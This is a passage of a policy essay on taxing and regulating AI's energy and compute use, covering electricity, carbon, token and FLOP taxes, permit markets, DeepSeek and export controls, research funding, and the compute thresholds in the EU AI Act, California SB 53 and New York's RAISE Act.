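Electricity is the simplest thing to tax. Faivre and Cen point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that utilities already meter it, although separating the electricity that serves AI from the rest is much harder. In the International Monetary Fund's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024), the economists Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin proposed that data centres pay 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for their carbon emissions, or 5.2 cents if the tax also covered the effect of air pollution on local health. They estimated that the tax could raise up to $18 billion a year. At the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, the higher rate would raise about $25 billion if nobody cut back. Google's median Gemini prompt would cost about a thousandth of a cent more.

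If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5.2-cent tax raises its price by 65%. At the site described earlier, whose machines draw 100 megawatts, lowering PUE by 0.1 saved $7 million a year, and the tax would add about $4.6 million to that saving. The tax would add much less to the incentive to improve algorithms. If electricity makes up 10% of the cost of an AI service, the tax raises the total cost by 6.5%. A method that halves the compute already saves close to 50 cents on each dollar of cost, and with the tax it would save about 53 cents, so the tax is unlikely to sway a developer who had ignored the original saving.

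The tax may still be worth having. A *Pigouvian* tax charges people for the harm they cause others, and when that harm is small relative to the value of the service, a small response to the tax is appropriate. But a tax at this level would change cooling systems more than it would change models.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) object in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that a flat tax on electricity also treats clean and dirty sites alike. In *Cryptocarbon*, Hebous (2023) found that the right rate for a similar tax on cryptocurrency mining varied with each country's sources of electricity. The IMF article partly answers the objection by suggesting credits for operators who sign contracts for zero-emission power. It presents a broad carbon price, coordinated across countries, as the better option, and says that limiting warming to 2 degrees requires measures equivalent to a carbon price of $85 a ton by 2030.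 At that price, a site supplied by a coal plant that emits a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would pay 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a site supplied by wind would pay almost nothing.

A carbon price rewards efficiency where the power is dirty. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites measurements in which storing a model's weights in 4 bits cut the energy per token by roughly 40 to 75%, so a provider that did this would pay less for carbon on every token. But an operator can also avoid the charge by buying clean power, without making its models more efficient. In the EU, power stations need permits under a limit on total emissions. If data centres use less electricity, the stations need fewer permits, and other emitters may use the spare ones.

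A tax on FLOP would directly reward algorithmic savings, such as smaller and sparser models and shorter answers. It would not reward better cooling, better chips or quantisation, which leaves the number of operations unchanged. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare it with a tax on tokens. If a company halves the FLOP it needs to write the same 1,000 tokens, its FLOP tax halves but its token tax stays the same. They count this in favour of the token tax, because they want to replace the revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers, and those 1,000 tokens still displace as much work as before. For a government that wants efficiency, this is a defect, because the token tax does not reward the company for using less compute per token.

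The contrast is weaker for the tax they actually describe, which is a percentage of the provider's bill. If the company passes on its saving by halving its price, the tax halves too. A fixed charge per token would reward using fewer tokens, but it would track energy use only roughly. In the earlier comparison of two models, the reasoning model used five times as much energy per task as the older one but would incur ten times the charge.

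Token taxes are also hard to audit. A company can split the same text into a different number of tokens, secretly serve a cheaper model, or under-report its model's hidden reasoning tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that when a company reports suspiciously few tokens, the tax office should tax it on the average number for that kind of model. A company that had trained its model to be brief would then pay tax on tokens the model never generated, unless a full audit cleared it.

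Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would tax tokens only when they reach a final consumer, so a software company could run coding agents all day and pay no token tax. They treat a tax on compute as a tax on capital, which discourages investment. It would become a main source of revenue only if AI systems came to produce most economic value and absorb much of it for their own purposes. Their reasoning is about the least damaging way to raise money, and doesn't justify letting businesses pollute without charge. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, also wants a token tax to raise revenue. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports that he would spend the money on a jobs programme.

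| What the government charges for | How a developer can lower the bill | What the charge ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Better cooling, chips or methods; shorter answers | How clean the electricity is |
| Carbon | The same, or cleaner electricity | Waste of clean electricity |
| Reserved grid capacity | Steadier, more predictable use | Most changes in total energy |
| FLOP | Smaller or sparser models; better methods; shorter answers | Cooling, chips and quantisation |
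| Tokens | Shorter answers | Energy and compute per token |
| Revenue | Lower prices | Every kind of efficiency |

Charges for reserved capacity can even discourage saving electricity. Ohio's regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, so that other customers don't pay for power lines built for demand that never arrives. An operator that has reserved 100 megawatts and cuts its need from 95 to 70 still pays for 85, so it has a strong incentive to use the spare 15 for more computing.

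### Virginia's tax and the plans in Congress

Virginia's legislature approved a tax on data centres' electricity in June 2026. According to National Law Review's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*, the rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028, and it applies even to wind and solar power that a site generates for itself. At the 100-megawatt site, the tax would add less than $1 million to the $7 million that a better PUE saves.

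Virginia will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to each operator's electricity use. The tax reaches that limit at about 55 TWh a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026) puts the expected revenue at $1.2 billion over two years, so lawmakers seem to expect to reach the limit in both. Above the limit, the effective rate falls as data centres use more electricity. At 110 TWh a year, they would pay 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour after refunds. A tax meant to correct harm would keep the same rate as use grew. National Law Review concludes that the purpose was to balance the budget.

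The same budget kept an exemption from the 5.3% sales tax on servers and software, which costs the state about $1.9 billion a year. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the 100-megawatt site would hold 80,000 chips. Bornstein and Bedi value a leading chip at $30,000, so the purchase would total $2.4 billion and the exemption would save the buyer about $127 million. The new tax would take 13 years to raise as much. The exemption makes it cheaper to replace old chips with efficient ones, but also to add more chips.

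Most of the federal proposals take no account of efficiency. Senator Ron Wyden, who will lead the Senate's tax committee from 2027, has drafted a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre services. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) says he has not settled the rate, while Senator Ruben Gallego proposes 10%. An operator that halved its electricity use without changing its prices would pay the same tax. The tax could also be heavy. A 3% tax on revenue takes 60% of the profit of a company that earns 5 cents on each dollar of sales. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that total tax rates could exceed 100% of profits in some parts of the country.

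Wyden would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including the research credit, which may support some of the work on better methods. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) suggests that Congress is more likely to remove such breaks than to pass the new tax. Senator Mark Warner's narrower bill would stop data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once, which would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Sites with a high enough certification under LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, would keep the deduction. This exemption mainly rewards the efficiency of the building, where the most modern sites have little left to save.

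### A market in permits

A government that taxes electricity sets the price and lets companies decide how much to use. Under *cap-and-trade*, it limits the quantity by issuing a fixed number of permits, and the price depends on what companies pay each other for them. The EU, California and South Korea run such markets for carbon emissions.

Bornstein and Bedi propose one for AI. It would cover inference for consumers, at companies above some level of FLOP, and leave out training because they fear that a cap there would harm research. Each company would receive a number of free allowances every year:

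*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*O* is the company's output, defined as the number of FLOP it uses. *B* is a benchmark for the energy used per FLOP. *C* is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could raise for a company with clean power or lower for one that broke the rules. If the company's own energy per FLOP is *E*, its allowances cover *F* = *A* ÷ *E* operations. The company could sell any surplus or save it for a later year, and would face a harsh penalty for exceeding its allowances.

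Suppose two companies each use 100 units of FLOP and the benchmark is 0.9 units of energy per FLOP, so each receives 90 allowances. The first company uses 0.8 units of energy per FLOP and needs only 80 allowances. The second uses 1 unit per FLOP and needs 100, so it buys the first company's ten spare allowances. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies would earn money this way and become better able to compete with large ones.

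They also offer a proof that the market reduces computation. A company chooses an amount of compute *x* to maximise its utility:

*u* = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *a* × *x*

The first term is the model's loss, which falls as the company uses more compute, at a rate that depends on *k*. The second is the cost, at *a* per unit. The company does best when one more unit improves the loss by exactly what it costs, so that *k* × *x*⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = *a*. Solving for *x* gives the equilibrium without a permit market:

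*x* = (*k* ÷ *a*)¹ᐟ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾

In the market, the company can also sell *y* units of its allowance at a price *b*, or buy them if *y* is negative. It now maximises

*u* = −*x*⁻ᵏ − *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*, with *x* + *y* ≤ *F*

Unused allowances are worth money, so the company uses or sells all of them, and *y* = *F* − *x*. Each unit of compute now costs *a* for the computing and *b* for the permit it could have sold. The second equilibrium is therefore

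*x* = (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))¹ᐟ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and *y* = *F* − *x*

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the company uses √(1 ÷ 0.01) = 10 units when there is no permit market. With permits priced at *b* = 0.01, it uses √(1 ÷ 0.02), or about 7.1. If it received permits for 10 units, it would sell 2.9, and its utility would rise from −0.20 to −0.18. If it received permits for 5, it would buy 2.1, and its utility would fall to −0.23. Its utility is higher than with no market if it receives permits for more than about 8.3 units.

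### What the proof leaves out

The company in this model saves compute by accepting a worse result, with its loss rising from 0.10 to 0.14. The equations don't include the option of investing in a better method or chip. The proof therefore shows that companies use less compute when it costs more, as buyers do with almost any good.

Permits have no special role either, because a government could get the same result by charging a tax and returning the money. Substituting *y* = *F* − *x* turns the utility into −*x*⁻ᵏ − (*a* + *b*) × *x* + *b* × *F*. The company cannot change the last term, so it behaves exactly as it would under a tax of *b* per unit, and the free permits amount to a cash gift.

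The price *b* is also an assumption, though in a real market it depends on how many permits exist. Suppose all companies are identical and each receives permits for 10 units. None needs more than 10, so all want to sell and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero and each company keeps using 10 units. The price reaches 0.01 only if the regulator limits permits to 7.1 units per company. Every company is then worse off than before, at −0.21, because none has a surplus to sell. The gains that Bornstein and Bedi plot for companies with generous allowances therefore cannot extend to the whole industry.

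A small change to the model does produce an incentive for efficiency. If a better method makes each unit of compute do the work of *e* units, the loss becomes 1 ÷ (*e* × *x*). Doubling *e* is then worth 0.059 to the company without a permit market and 0.083 with permits priced at 0.01, or 41% more. A price on compute can therefore make research into better methods more worthwhile, but this permit price (*b* = 0.01) doubles the cost of computing. A tax that raised the cost by 6.5%, like the electricity tax above, would raise the value of the better method by only 3%.

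The allocation formula would undo much of even this. Suppose the first company in the example finds a way to answer the same questions with half the FLOP. Its output, as the formula defines it, falls from 100 to 50. Once its allocation is updated, it receives 45 allowances, needs 40, and has five to sell instead of ten. If it had made its answers twice as long instead, it would have received 180 allowances, needed 160 and sold 20. The formula rewards the company for using less energy per FLOP, through more efficient chips and buildings or lower-precision arithmetic, but penalises it for finding an algorithm that needs fewer FLOP.

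A delay in adjusting permits would soften this. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of using a two-year rolling average of output, which would give the company a temporary surplus of permits after its discovery. But a company that knows this year's FLOP will bring it permits later has less reason to economise now. If its energy per FLOP matches the benchmark, each unit it uses eventually earns it a permit for one more. The permits then cost it almost nothing, and in the worked example its use rises back from 7.1 towards 10.

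The formula also doesn't cap the total number of allowances. If every company doubles its FLOP, the regulator issues twice as many. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall over time and so reduce the number of FLOP. A falling benchmark gives companies fewer allowances per FLOP, but if their energy use per FLOP falls just as quickly, those allowances cover as much computation as before.

### A fixed cap, an allocation by task, and companies that leave

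The most direct repair is to set the number of permits in advance and base them on metered electricity instead of FLOP. Shorter answers, better chips and better algorithms would then all free up permits, and total electricity use could not exceed the cap even if people used more AI as it became cheaper. The regulator could auction the permits or give them out according to past use. Allocating them by past use would favour the largest companies and make newcomers buy from their rivals, which is the opposite of what Bornstein and Bedi want. They also cite research that found this kind of allocation less effective at encouraging investment in efficient technology.

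The other repair keeps free allocation but defines output as completed tasks. In the earlier comparison, an older model used 1,100 joules per task and a newer one 5,600. With a benchmark of 2,000 joules, the older model's provider would have 900 joules' worth of permits to sell for each task, and the newer model's provider would have to buy 3,600. This rewards providers for answering with fewer FLOP and for succeeding, since a failed attempt earns no permits. But a regulator would have to decide how many translations equal one mathematical proof, and providers would gain by splitting one job into many. Allocation by task caps the total only if the regulator first fixes the number of permits and uses completed tasks only to set each company's share.

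Under either repair, a rule that covers only inference would push computation into training. A developer who needs permits for inference has more reason to train a smaller model on more data. This saves energy overall if the model is popular, but wastes some if few people use it.

Providers can also move inference to places where permits or electricity taxes do not apply, because a question can reach another country in a fraction of a second. The cost of leaving depends on what a company has already built. Virginia's tax would cost the 100-megawatt site about $9.6 million a year, or 0.4% of what its chips cost. That is too little to make a company move a working data centre, but it might affect where the company builds the next one. The IMF's higher rate would cost the site about $46 million a year.

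Bornstein and Bedi call such relocation *AI leakage* and choose free allowances to prevent it. Their formula, though flawed, helps here because a company that moves its computing abroad loses the allowances tied to that computing. If free allowances depended only on past use, a company could serve customers from abroad and sell its allowances at home. So a regulator cannot fully protect both the incentive to use less and the incentive to stay.

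Charging at the point of sale would avoid this dilemma. Irwin and colleagues would collect their token tax where the customer is, regardless of where the servers are. A government could do the same for energy by charging each provider for the electricity used to produce the answers it sells in the country. It might assume a high figure unless the provider documented a lower one. The charge would reach foreign providers, but not companies that run open-weight models themselves. It could also start a trade dispute. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the revenue of American digital companies, and they recommend that groups of countries act together.

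### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Bornstein and Bedi think a shortage of compute has already worked as an incentive in one case. From October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek then combined a mixture-of-experts design with a way of compressing the data a model keeps in memory as it processes text, and matched leading models at a fraction of their training and inference costs. Bornstein and Bedi conclude that much milder incentives could steer other companies toward efficiency.

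Some of DeepSeek's engineering looks like a response to the export controls. The company trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version for the Chinese market that computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic, and scheduled the training run so that computing and communication overlapped. Engineers with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money.

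The larger savings are harder to attribute to scarcity. Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts language models in 2017, when they had as many chips as anyone. Compressing a model's working memory makes it cheaper to serve, which is useful in any country. Companies that could buy chips freely also became more efficient. For example, Google made its 33-fold saving, and one of the two sharp price falls that Zhu found came with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

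DeepSeek also had better access to chips than the story suggests, because its parent company, an investment fund, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the restrictions began. The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of V3 covers only the final training run, not the earlier research. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the general rate of progress. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but the comparison is reasonable, because catching up is usually cheaper than leading. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. If it did, part of the saving came from relying on OpenAI's compute.

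A single success is weak evidence that scarcity makes developers more efficient, since dozens of Chinese developers faced the same controls and few did as well. Scarcity can also slow efficiency gains, because finding the best methods may require large experiments. The existence of controls doesn't show how scarce the chips were. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore helped supply restricted chips to China. They also report a push in Congress for stricter controls.

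The export controls probably changed which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little sign that they raised the overall rate of progress. They are weak evidence of what a small tax would do, because a company that pays a tax can still buy as many chips as it can afford. Using such controls deliberately to promote efficiency would also backfire on safety grounds, because DeepSeek published its methods and anyone can now train with them.

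### Paying for better methods

Governments can also pay for efficiency through tax credits or refunds. In one option that Bornstein and Bedi list, a developer pays a deposit in proportion to the energy a training run is expected to use, and gets part of it back if the run turns out more efficient. This would give the developer a reason to forecast high energy use. Payments for savings that have already happened can be calculated more reliably, but they may reward improvements that developers would have made anyway. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell from about 7.9 watt-hours to 0.24 in a year. At 5.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour saved, a subsidy would have paid about $400,000 per billion prompts for an improvement that Google made without one.

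Research grants can do better if they go to work that companies avoid. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £42 million to Scaling Compute, a programme that aims to cut the hardware cost of training large models at least a thousandfold. It supports unconventional designs, including analogue and optical circuits, that could not directly replace the chips and software companies use now. At the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in hardware price performance cited earlier, the industry would need about 26 years to reach that target, so success within a decade would clearly go beyond what companies would have achieved anyway. By the formula in the section on safety, it would also bring a given model within reach of small actors more than six years sooner.

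Success is far from certain, and the budget is only about a fortieth of the cost of the chips in one 100-megawatt site. Start-ups with private investors also work on such hardware, and some of that work would go ahead without a grant. A fair test would be to compare the funded projects with those ARIA nearly chose, and count how many of the rejected teams found money elsewhere.

DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, funds a programme called Mapping Machine Learning to Physics (ML2P). It aims to relate a model's performance to the joules it uses, so that designers can trade one against the other before building a system. Soldiers in the field have limited batteries, so the military has a use for such a tool that few cloud companies share. The work is therefore less likely to happen without public money than another general effort to speed up chatbots. Its main benefit to civilian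 policy might be better measurement, since a regulator can't enforce an energy limit if designers can't predict how much energy their systems will use.

Even when publicly funded research clearly succeeds, it is hard to judge its additionality, meaning how much of the result depended on the funding. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published FlashAttention, which reorders the calculations that relate tokens to each other so that the chip fetches less data from memory. It trained GPT-2 up to three times faster without changing the result, and developers across the industry adopted it. US federal agencies were among the funders, and open publication let everyone benefit. However, researchers at Google had described a related way of saving memory a few months earlier, so the grants may have produced a better program sooner rather than the idea itself.

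### Public buyers and public computers

France has tried to define what an efficient purchase would be. In June 2024 the standards body AFNOR published a specification for frugal AI, drawn up with the ecology ministry. A service counts as frugal if its owner has shown that a less demanding solution would not do the job, if the producer and the customer follow good practices, and if the intended uses are meant to stay within the planet's ecological limits. The specification, which recommends 31 practices, is voluntary, but public buyers can write its requirements into their tenders. France has also offered about €40 million for demonstration projects in frugal AI with local authorities.

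The first of these conditions goes beyond efficiency, because it concerns whether to use AI for the task at all. It may also save the most, since a buyer who already wants an AI service has other reasons to choose an efficient one. Suppose a ministry runs ten million tasks a year and could use either model from the earlier comparison. The older model would save it about $220,000 in fees, while the electricity saved would be worth only about $1,000. A ministry that watches its budget would choose the older model even without a specification, as long as it did the work equally well.

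Procurement can also change which customers get which products without improving the products. A provider that already has an efficient model and a wasteful one can offer the efficient one to the government and keep selling the other to everybody else. A tender is more likely to change what providers do if it requires something they do not yet supply, such as measured energy per completed task. Once a provider has set up the metering and accounting for one large customer, it can give other customers the same figures at little extra cost.

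Public supercomputers are mostly meant to let researchers outside the large companies take part in AI research, rather than to make AI more efficient. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a machine in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips that opened fully in 2025. In the United States, a pilot for a National AI Research Resource has given researchers time on government and company machines since January 2024. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. Such machines add directly to electricity use, and they make AI more efficient only if researchers use them to find methods that they could not have found on smaller machines.

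A machine of Isambard-AI's size could test whether an idea that works on a small model still works on a large one. It could also identify ideas that small tests would miss because their benefits appear only at scale. If its chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the whole machine would perform 10²² FLOP in about an hour and a quarter, and 10²⁴ in five to six days, which is enough for such tests. Few universities can otherwise run them.

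Access to public computers doesn't by itself lead developers to use efficient methods. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on a French public supercomputer, with a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. They followed the expensive approach common at the time, using about 366 billion tokens of text, or two per parameter, when DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended about twenty. The project did contribute information, because the researchers measured the electricity used (about 433 megawatt-hours) and published a full account of the emissions, which large companies rarely do for a single model.

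Free computing time also removes the price that a tax is meant to raise. A researcher who receives a million chip-hours has no reason to use only half of them unless she can keep the rest for another project. Agencies could allow that, or reserve part of each machine for replicating promising methods at larger scale. Public machines usually attract more good proposals than they can serve, so an agency could also measure what access achieves by choosing at random among proposals of equal quality and comparing what the winners and losers publish over the next few years.

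## What can an efficiency target mean when methods change within months?

A government that sets an efficiency target has to predict what developers would achieve without one, because a target below that level changes nothing. This is fairly easy to predict for a building but very hard for an algorithm. Several legislatures have written training compute thresholds into law, and these show how quickly a fixed number goes out of date.

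### Targets with a physical floor

PUE cannot fall below 1, so a regulator knows in advance how much a limit can achieve. Starting from the industry average of 1.52, a site that reached 1.3 would save about 14% of its electricity, and one that reached 1 would save 34%. No site can improve on a PUE of 1.3 by more than 23%, so a limit written in 2026 will probably still separate efficient buildings from inefficient ones in 2036.

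Chips also have a minimum energy use, but today's chips are too far above it for it to be useful in setting a target. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum.

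Nobody has derived the minimum compute that a given capability requires. The human brain offers a rough comparison. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does. Thirty years at that rate is about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than many companies now use to train one model. Carlsmith's range covers several orders of magnitude, and a newborn brain already contains the results of evolution, so the comparison suggests only that large savings in compute may still be possible.

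The past trend is a poor basis for a single efficiency target because it depends heavily on the level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute image classifiers needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.9 a year. At 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, or fell by a factor of roughly 250,000 a year, a pace that nobody could keep up for long. A target based on either rate would be useless at the other level of accuracy.

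### Asking for what would happen anyway

Suppose a law requires developers to halve, within two years, the training compute they need for a given result. If methods improve 3× a year anyway, developers will need only a ninth as much by then. They would meet the target in less than eight months without changing anything in response to the law. The law would require extra effort only if progress fell below about 1.4× a year, slower than all the central estimates described earlier.

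A stricter target runs into the uncertainty of those estimates. The extra effort it demands is

demand beyond the trend = required factor ÷ (yearly improvement)^years

| Duty over two years | If methods improve 2.1× a year | If 3× | If 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut compute to a half | nothing extra | nothing extra | nothing extra |
| Cut compute to a tenth | 2.3× beyond the trend | 1.1× | nothing extra |
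| Cut compute to a fiftieth | 11× | 5.6× | nothing extra |

A duty to reach a fiftieth could therefore be impossible to meet or require no extra effort, and a legislature would not know which when it voted. It would also learn little from the outcome, because if developers met the target, they might have done so anyway, and if they missed it, the cause might be a general slowdown.

The effect of an efficiency limit is easier to measure for data center buildings because their average efficiency has changed little. Uptime Institute's yearly average PUE has stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 since 2018, so a sudden drop after a new limit would be good evidence that the limit worked. An evaluator could also compare sites just above the EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold with sites just below it. No such comparison exists for training methods, because only a few companies work at the frontier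 and a method one develops to comply with a law soon spreads to companies the law doesn't cover.

If the law measures each company's efficiency against its own past, a company can exaggerate its progress. It might train one model wastefully in the base year, or compare its new method with a very old one. It can also distil the new model from a larger one and count only the compute used to train the smaller model. An independent auditor could prevent some of this by fixing the task, the reference method and the list of activities that count, but those choices would then determine most of the measured progress.

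### The thresholds in law

The European Union, California and New York each use a compute threshold to decide which developers have safety duties. Such a threshold isn't an efficiency target, since it doesn't oblige anyone to use less compute. But it faces the same difficulty, because the capability developers can get from a given amount of compute keeps changing.

| Law | Training compute | What crossing the threshold triggers | Status in December 2026 |
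|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluations; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model and reports of critical incidents; for large developers, also a published safety framework and risk assessments sent to the state | In force |
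| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (as amended up to July 2026). A provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block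 market access* (2026).

The two American laws use both compute and revenue to decide which rules apply to a developer. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must write a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York first defined large developers by their spending on compute, but switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

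All three laws count compute from fine-tuning and other later training as well as from the first run. Heim and Koessler (2024) had advised against this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They pointed out that the scaling laws linking compute to performance describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to total compute, and that many small developers would have to recalculate the total for every version.

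That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI, in an essay with policy writers at Google DeepMind, reports that the compute used to train models to reason grew about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of training compute. Reasoning training also adds more capability per FLOP than pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-4o scored 48%, although o1's extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. That comparison relies on a guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also had more time to reason about each answer. Still, if so little compute can add so much capability, two models with the same total FLOP may differ widely in capability, depending on how the compute was split between stages. The essay argues that periodic updates to the threshold would be enough if only pre-training methods were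 changing, but probably won't be enough now.

### How fast the thresholds erode

If a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and methods improve by a factor of *r* a year, three years from now it will take 10²⁵ ÷ *r*³ FLOP. The third column below uses the estimate, from the draft treaty described earlier, that sixteen H100 chips perform 10²² FLOP in a week.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years | Time on sixteen H100s | Years until it takes 10²³ FLOP |
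|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²³ | 37 weeks | 4.2 |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²² | about a month | 2.6 |
| 10× | 10²² | one week | 2 |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 47 minutes | 1.1 |

The last row shows what the highest published estimate implies. That estimate rests on short periods of rapid catch-up, and there is little reason to expect three such years in a row. Even the other rows are a problem for a fixed threshold. The last column matters in the EU because a model counts as general-purpose only above 10²³ FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. If efficiency improves 6× a year, a model equivalent to one that now carries the heaviest duties could fall below that line in under three years.

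The EU's compute threshold has already eroded somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, beat it on most common tests with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than a third of the threshold. The Commission could have designated such a model, but the presumption did not apply to it.

Meanwhile, the number of models above the threshold is growing because developers also use more compute. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model in the EU whose developer had officially reported that it exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, and of a few others that probably did. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a total of 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. A fixed threshold can therefore include too many models and still miss some that matter.

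### Lower it or raise it?

Lowering a threshold to keep up with better methods, as Barnett says governments must, also catches more harmless models, because not all developers use the best methods. Suppose the most efficient developer can reach a dangerous capability with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer whose methods are a year behind needs three times as much, and one two years behind needs nine times. A threshold of 3.7 × 10²³ therefore also covers models that these slower developers train with more compute than the threshold but less than they need to reach the capability. There are many such models, because training at this scale is cheap. A threshold of 4.6 × 10²² would even cover GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and is far weaker than models people now run on a laptop.

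Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany asked for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The relief might be smaller than they hope, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, so a tenfold increase would remove only about half of the 165.

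Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold should continue to single those models out. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that follows them rises from 10²⁵ FLOP to 6.4 × 10²⁶ after three years. A threshold tied to a fixed capability would instead fall to 3.7 × 10²³ over the same period if methods become three times as efficient each year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 1,700, so a single number cannot serve both purposes.

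Heim and Koessler describe further reasons to raise the threshold. Regulators may learn that models they once worried about are fairly harmless, society may become better at coping with a given capability, and falling prices bring smaller companies into scope. They estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million in 2024. If hardware price performance improves 1.3× a year, the same run costs about $3.2 million three years later. Because these reasons favor a higher threshold, the rate at which methods improve is only an upper limit on how quickly the threshold should fall. But a virus-design capability that was dangerous in 2026 won't become safe just because many companies have it, so falling cost is a poor reason to stop looking for it.

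### The defence of a rough filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can estimate the compute before there is a model to test. The calculation takes little work and doesn't reveal trade secrets. As long as its methods stay the same, a company can't cut its compute to avoid the threshold without getting a worse model. Other laws use similar filters, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful.

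A rough threshold is acceptable if crossing it has mild consequences. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then has to do some paperwork and testing, after which the model can be exempted from further requirements. Wrongly catching a harmless model would be much more serious if the threshold triggered a ban. The EU's duties mostly fit this defence, because a provider can contest the presumption that they apply to its model. Heim and Koessler would use evaluation results to decide what further precautions a company must take.

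The defence is weaker for models that the filter misses, since nobody looks at them. The EU can designate such models, but neither American state's definition of a frontier model has an equivalent. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous and need new legislation. Regulators also rely on the compute figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to check them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers could confirm some of the figures, but a company that owns its chips has no outside provider to do so.

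### Five ways to keep a target current

The design of a threshold or target determines who can manipulate it and how long it lasts.

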